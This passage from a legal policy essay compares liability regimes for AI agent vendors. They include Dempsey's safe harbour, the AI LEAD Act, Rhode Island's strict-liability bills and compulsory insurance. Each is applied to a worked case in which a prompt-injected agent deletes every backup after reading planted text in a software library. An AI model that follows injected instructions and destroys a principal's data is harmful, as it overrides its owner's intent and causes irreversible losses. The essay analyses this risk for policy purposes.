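The safe harbour would then determine what else the vendor must have done. Dempsey found no existing framework for secure development definitive enough to use. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, could eventually help. It directs the US standards agency NIST to publish standards and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

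A safe harbour with the wrong conditions could protect vendors without making anyone safer. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 to shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published their models' design specifications. Publishing them could help a buyer choose a model, but it doesn't make the model harder to hijack.

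### Warranties and Geer's choice

Makers of physical goods once disclaimed liability much as software companies do now. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, notes that courts threw out those disclaimers as strict liability spread but left the ones for software in place. In *Henningsen* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce a carmaker's disclaimer after a new car's steering failed and the buyer's wife was injured. Those cases mostly concerned injured people, so they are weaker support for a company that has lost income.

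The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a warranty for software in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2009). Sellers would promise that their software has no material hidden defects that they know of, and no contract could exclude this promise. The *Principles* are recommendations to courts and have no legal force of their own.

This warranty would help the manufacturer only in some cases. Prompt injection in general is public knowledge, so it is hardly a hidden defect. A working attack that a researcher had privately reported to the vendor would be a much better example. The rule would give vendors a reason to disclose what they know, but it could also discourage testing, since a vendor that doesn't look for defects would know of fewer to disclose.

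Dan Geer, then security chief at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, proposed a liability rule in a 2014 speech at the Black Hat security conference that would give software makers a choice. If they supplied complete source code that customers could build themselves, and a licence to disable any part of it, they would owe at most a refund. Otherwise they would be liable for whatever damage the software caused in normal use.

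Under Geer's rule, the vendor of a closed agent could owe the full $40m, because the manufacturer was using the agent for routine security work. If the vendor had published the code, it would owe only a refund of at most $600,000, about what the manufacturer can recover now. Publishing the code is a weaker safeguard for AI than for ordinary software. An owner can remove the agent's ability to delete files by editing ordinary code, but can't find and delete the part of a language model that makes it follow strangers' instructions.

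### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, and breach of an express warranty. They would also be strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, even if they had taken all possible care.

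The vendor's argument that every language model has the same flaw would probably matter most in a claim for careless design, where the claimant must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Perhaps no model resists every injection, but the claimant could argue that a separate approval step for deletions was an alternative design. The bill doesn't require this proof for strict liability. It also doesn't define "unreasonably dangerous", so courts would have to decide whether an agent that anyone might hijack qualifies.

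A claimant must also show that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm. Unlike the EU directive, the bill has no rule that the maker remains liable despite an outsider's act. The vendor could therefore still blame the attacker, and the arguments would be the same as in a negligence case.

It is unclear whether the manufacturer could sue under the bill. The bill defines a claimant as any "person", including a corporation, and counts financial injury as harm. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary mentions suits by "private actors". But section 301, which creates the right to sue, lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* that "individual" in another statute meant a human being. If courts read section 301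 the same way, the manufacturer could not sue under it.

Section 201 might help the manufacturer more. Under it, a contract term between developer and deployer is unenforceable if it waives rights, rules out a forum or "unreasonably limits liability", including liability under state law. So the manufacturer could bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law and argue that a cap of 1.5% of its loss is unreasonable. It might also escape an arbitration clause. The state's economic loss rule could still defeat the claim.

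The bill treats both the vendor and the model provider as developers because each designs or produces an AI system. A claimant needs no contract with either. The bill makes no exception for open-source software, so a volunteer who distributed a free agent could face strict liability under it, but not under the EU directive.

The manufacturer is a deployer, and is normally liable for the product only if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. But if the vendor is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, section 302 lets victims hold the deployer liable in the vendor's place. A manufacturer that bought from a small vendor could have to pay outsiders for harm caused by the vendor's defect, then seek reimbursement from the insolvent vendor.

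The AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. It seems unlikely to become law soon. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced, eleven months after the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A draft of a much wider AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a title with nearly the same headings as the AI LEAD Act.

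### Rhode Island's bill and Weil's argument

State representatives in Rhode Island have twice proposed strict liability for whoever trains an AI model. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) protected only people who weren't using the model, and covered only models that had cost more than $100m to train and certain versions of those models. The Assembly's 2026 bill of the same title dropped both limits, so the manufacturer might have had a claim under it as a user. The text doesn't make clear whether "injuries" include lost income, or whether a contract can waive the claim.

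Under the bill, a developer must pay, "regardless of the degree of care" it exercised, if its AI does something that a court would consider negligence, another civil wrong or a crime had an adult human done it. A human analyst who deleted every backup because a stranger's note in a software library said to would almost certainly be negligent. This test is therefore hard on developers of language models, which can fall for simple tricks that people usually don't.

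A skilled attacker might make the test easier for the developer to pass. If the planted text contained convincing forged evidence that the backups were infected, a careful analyst might have deleted them too. The 2026 bill then gives the developer an "absolute defense", which also covers claims under existing law. A developer that had trained its model carelessly could escape even an ordinary negligence claim because the model had behaved as well as a person. The bill could therefore have left some victims worse off than they are now. In the 2025 version, the defence applied only to strict liability.

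The developer also doesn't have to pay under the new rule if the harmful conduct resulted from negligence by the user, or by a company that modified the AI or built software around it. In the worked case, the manufacturer is the user and the vendor built the agent, so the model provider would owe nothing under strict liability if either was careless. The attacker's intention wouldn't exempt the provider, because the attacker is neither the user nor a company that modified the AI or built software around it.

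What's Up Newp, a local news site, reports that the sponsors wanted to fill a gap for victims of harm that no user intended or could have anticipated. It quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, who called the 2025 bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". The 2025 Senate version stalled when a committee held it for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the 2026 House bill also failed.

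Weil's own proposal goes further than either bill. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for strict liability for advanced AI, and for punitive damages that reflect the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100bn disaster, of which the developer could pay only $10bn. The $90bn it could not pay has an expected cost of $90m a year. If the same weakness causes ten ordinary hijackings a year, courts could add $9m to the damages in each, giving the developer a reason to prevent the disaster. However, courts would have difficulty estimating the probability of disaster, which they would need to set these damages.

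### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require vendors to carry liability insurance, as most countries require drivers to. The closest model for very large losses is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires owners of American nuclear reactors to carry insurance, now about $500m per site, and to share the cost of a larger accident at any reactor. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme in which developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm to outsiders, up to a limit, and would have to insure that liability.

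In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, who could include owners as well as vendors. The European Commission left this requirement out of the liability law it proposed two years later.

Compulsory insurance provides money to pay a successful claim, but it doesn't make the vendor liable. If the contract's cap holds, the vendor's insurer owes the manufacturer at most $600,000, whatever the size of the policy. If a court sets aside the cap and awards $24m, a vendor with $5m of its own and $20m of insurance could pay in full. If one flaw let attackers hijack 100 customers' agents, the same policy would provide only $200,000 for each customer.

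### The same questions for each design

The table assumes that no complete defence against prompt injection exists. Several of these designs are outlines, so the answers for them are less certain than those for the two bills.

| Design | Can a business claim its own loss? | Can a contract waive the claim? | Does the attack excuse the vendor? | What must the vendor have done? | Open-source agent or upstream model |
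|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 strategy | Yes | Not fully, if the vendor has market power | Probably not if it was careless | Taken reasonable precautions | Spares open-source developers of components |
| Dempsey | Up to the legislature | Up to the legislature | Probably not below the minimum | Avoided listed flaws and followed the set process | Up to the legislature |
| American Law Institute warranty | Yes, for buyers | No, though a cap on damages might survive | Not settled | Disclosed hidden defects it knew of | No warranty for free software |
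| Geer | Yes | Only by publishing the code | Not settled | Care is irrelevant | Refund only |
| AI LEAD Act | Doubtful under section 301 | No, if the term is unreasonable | Not automatically | Care is no defence to strict liability | No open-source exception; model provider can be liable |
| Rhode Island, 2026 | Unclear for lost income | Bill is silent | Not automatically | Trained a model that acts as carefully as a person | Model developer, if user and vendor weren't negligent |
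| Compulsory insurance (Trout) | No, only outsiders | Outsiders signed no contract | Probably not | Bought insurance | Developer of the model |

### US federal policy in late 2026

The Trump administration supports liability for AI developers but opposes most new rules about it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough and that few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes harm. Under existing law, the manufacturer would have to rely on a contract that limits its claim to $600,000.

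The government has also moved away from checking software security in advance. In June 2025, Trump cancelled a Biden-era plan to have federal software suppliers submit evidence of secure development for the government to verify. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that in September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". An injured owner cannot sue over a breach of a purely moral commitment.

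Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that by 1 October Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and it failed to take reasonable precautions.

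This would be a large change because the existing statute expressly bars civil claims for negligent software design. But liability under a hacking law usually depends on whether someone acted without authorisation, and the vendor could repeat the insurer's argument that the manufacturer had authorised its own agent. The bill seems better suited to an agent that breaks into someone else's systems.

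A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help the outsiders to whom the manufacturer owes $8m. The manufacturer itself might not count as a third party, because it is the vendor's own customer.

Senators have also negotiated over a duty of care for AI companies. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty that only the government can enforce might prevent some hijackings, but it wouldn't compensate the victims of those it failed to prevent.

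The same Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House draft from June, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Rhode Island's bill would be an obvious candidate for preemption. Ordinary negligence law should survive because it applies to everyone, though vendors might argue that a court targets AI development when it decides how a careful developer trains a model.

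In December 2025, Trump tried to restrain the states with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to review them. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, discusses the order, which doesn't address product liability. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states remain free to legislate until Congress or a court acts. There is some tension in the administration's position, because it prefers existing liability law, most of which is state law.

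The AI LEAD Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and would let states provide stronger protection.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that liability would slow AI down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, Republican senators stressed competition with China. The objection is especially strong for defensive agents, because attacks will continue while defenders negotiate insurance, and a company without an agent may suffer a break-in that the agent would have stopped.

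The usual reply is that liability mostly changes who pays for hijackings that happen anyway. In the accident model, making a careful vendor liable added only $0.1m to its annual fee. That reasoning holds if hijackings are independent. But if one flaw could hit 1,000 customers at once, even liability capped at $5m per customer would require $4.95bn of capital beyond a year's expected losses, on the earlier assumptions. At 10% a year, that capital would cost $495,000 per customer annually, nearly as much as the agent itself. A liability law would therefore need a limit for mass events, or a public backstop, to avoid driving vendors out of the market.

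Smaller vendors have a different worry, which is the cost of audits. A $200,000 audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $200m, but a fifth at one that earns $1m. Exempting small vendors would be a poor solution, because their agents can delete just as many backups. Requirements should instead depend on what the agent can reach, so that a company selling a read-only code reviewer has less to prove. Volunteers who publish free code are easier to exempt, and the 2023 strategy and Geer's proposal both did so in some form. The AI LEAD Act should do the same, since strict liability could otherwise discourage people from sharing tools that many defenders use.

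Standards can also go out of date before anyone enforces them. A rule from early 2026 about when users may switch on self-approval would have been outdated by August, when Anthropic made self-approval the default on several plans. Dempsey would let regulators base the minimum standard on flaws that attackers actually exploit, so Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law for each one. For agents, rules about permissions should last longer than rules about detecting particular attacks. For example, a ban on letting one agent delete both the data and every backup would make sense whatever method the next attacker used.

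Finally, lawyers doubt that courts can judge code. Hyperdimensional notes that negligence claims against software developers have struggled because the standard of care is hard to define. A clear list of prohibited flaws would spare courts much of the work of defining it, and Stanford's summary of *Standards for Software Liability* gives lower litigation costs as one of its aims. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Courts already decide cases about surgery and bridge design with the help of experts, and could probably judge an agent's permissions the same way, though perhaps not its training.

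### Two designs applied to the worked case

Dempsey's safe harbour and the AI LEAD Act give very different results. For this comparison, suppose the safe harbour is part of a law that lets companies sue and overrides liability caps if the vendor falls below the minimum. Where a court divides the fault, the vendor bears 60% and the manufacturer 40%, as in the earlier negligence example. The figures exclude the manufacturer's insurance.

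| Law and facts | Vendor pays | Manufacturer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour, vendor qualifies | $0.6m | $39.4m |
| Safe harbour, vendor fell below the minimum | $24m | $16m |
| AI LEAD Act, only individuals can use it | $3.3m | $36.7m |
| AI LEAD Act, manufacturer wins under state law and a court voids the cap | $24m | $16m |
| AI LEAD Act, amended so that companies can sue | $40m | $0 |

If the vendor qualifies for the safe harbour, the manufacturer is left with its claim under the contract, which is where it stands today.

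The $3.3m is the $600,000 cap plus $2.7m for households, supposing the customers in the earlier example of frozen heating systems were in the United States. Households could claim $0.5m more than under the EU directive because the AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm, so it would cover the hotel bills of families whose homes were undamaged.

The last row assumes the manufacturer proves a defect and that its own carelessness doesn't reduce the damages it recovers. The bill has no general rule on a claimant's carelessness, though a court might borrow one from state law. Without such a rule, the manufacturer in the accident model would stop taking care, and the total yearly cost would be $1.2m, compared with $0.9m under today's cap.

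A badly designed safe harbour could be nearly as costly. Suppose the vendor could qualify by spending $0.2m a year on paperwork that did nothing to prevent hijackings. It would choose this over spending $0.4m on real care. The manufacturer would still take care at a cost of $0.3m, and the expected loss would stay at $0.6m, for a total of $1.1m. If only real care qualified, both companies would take care and the total would fall to $0.8m.
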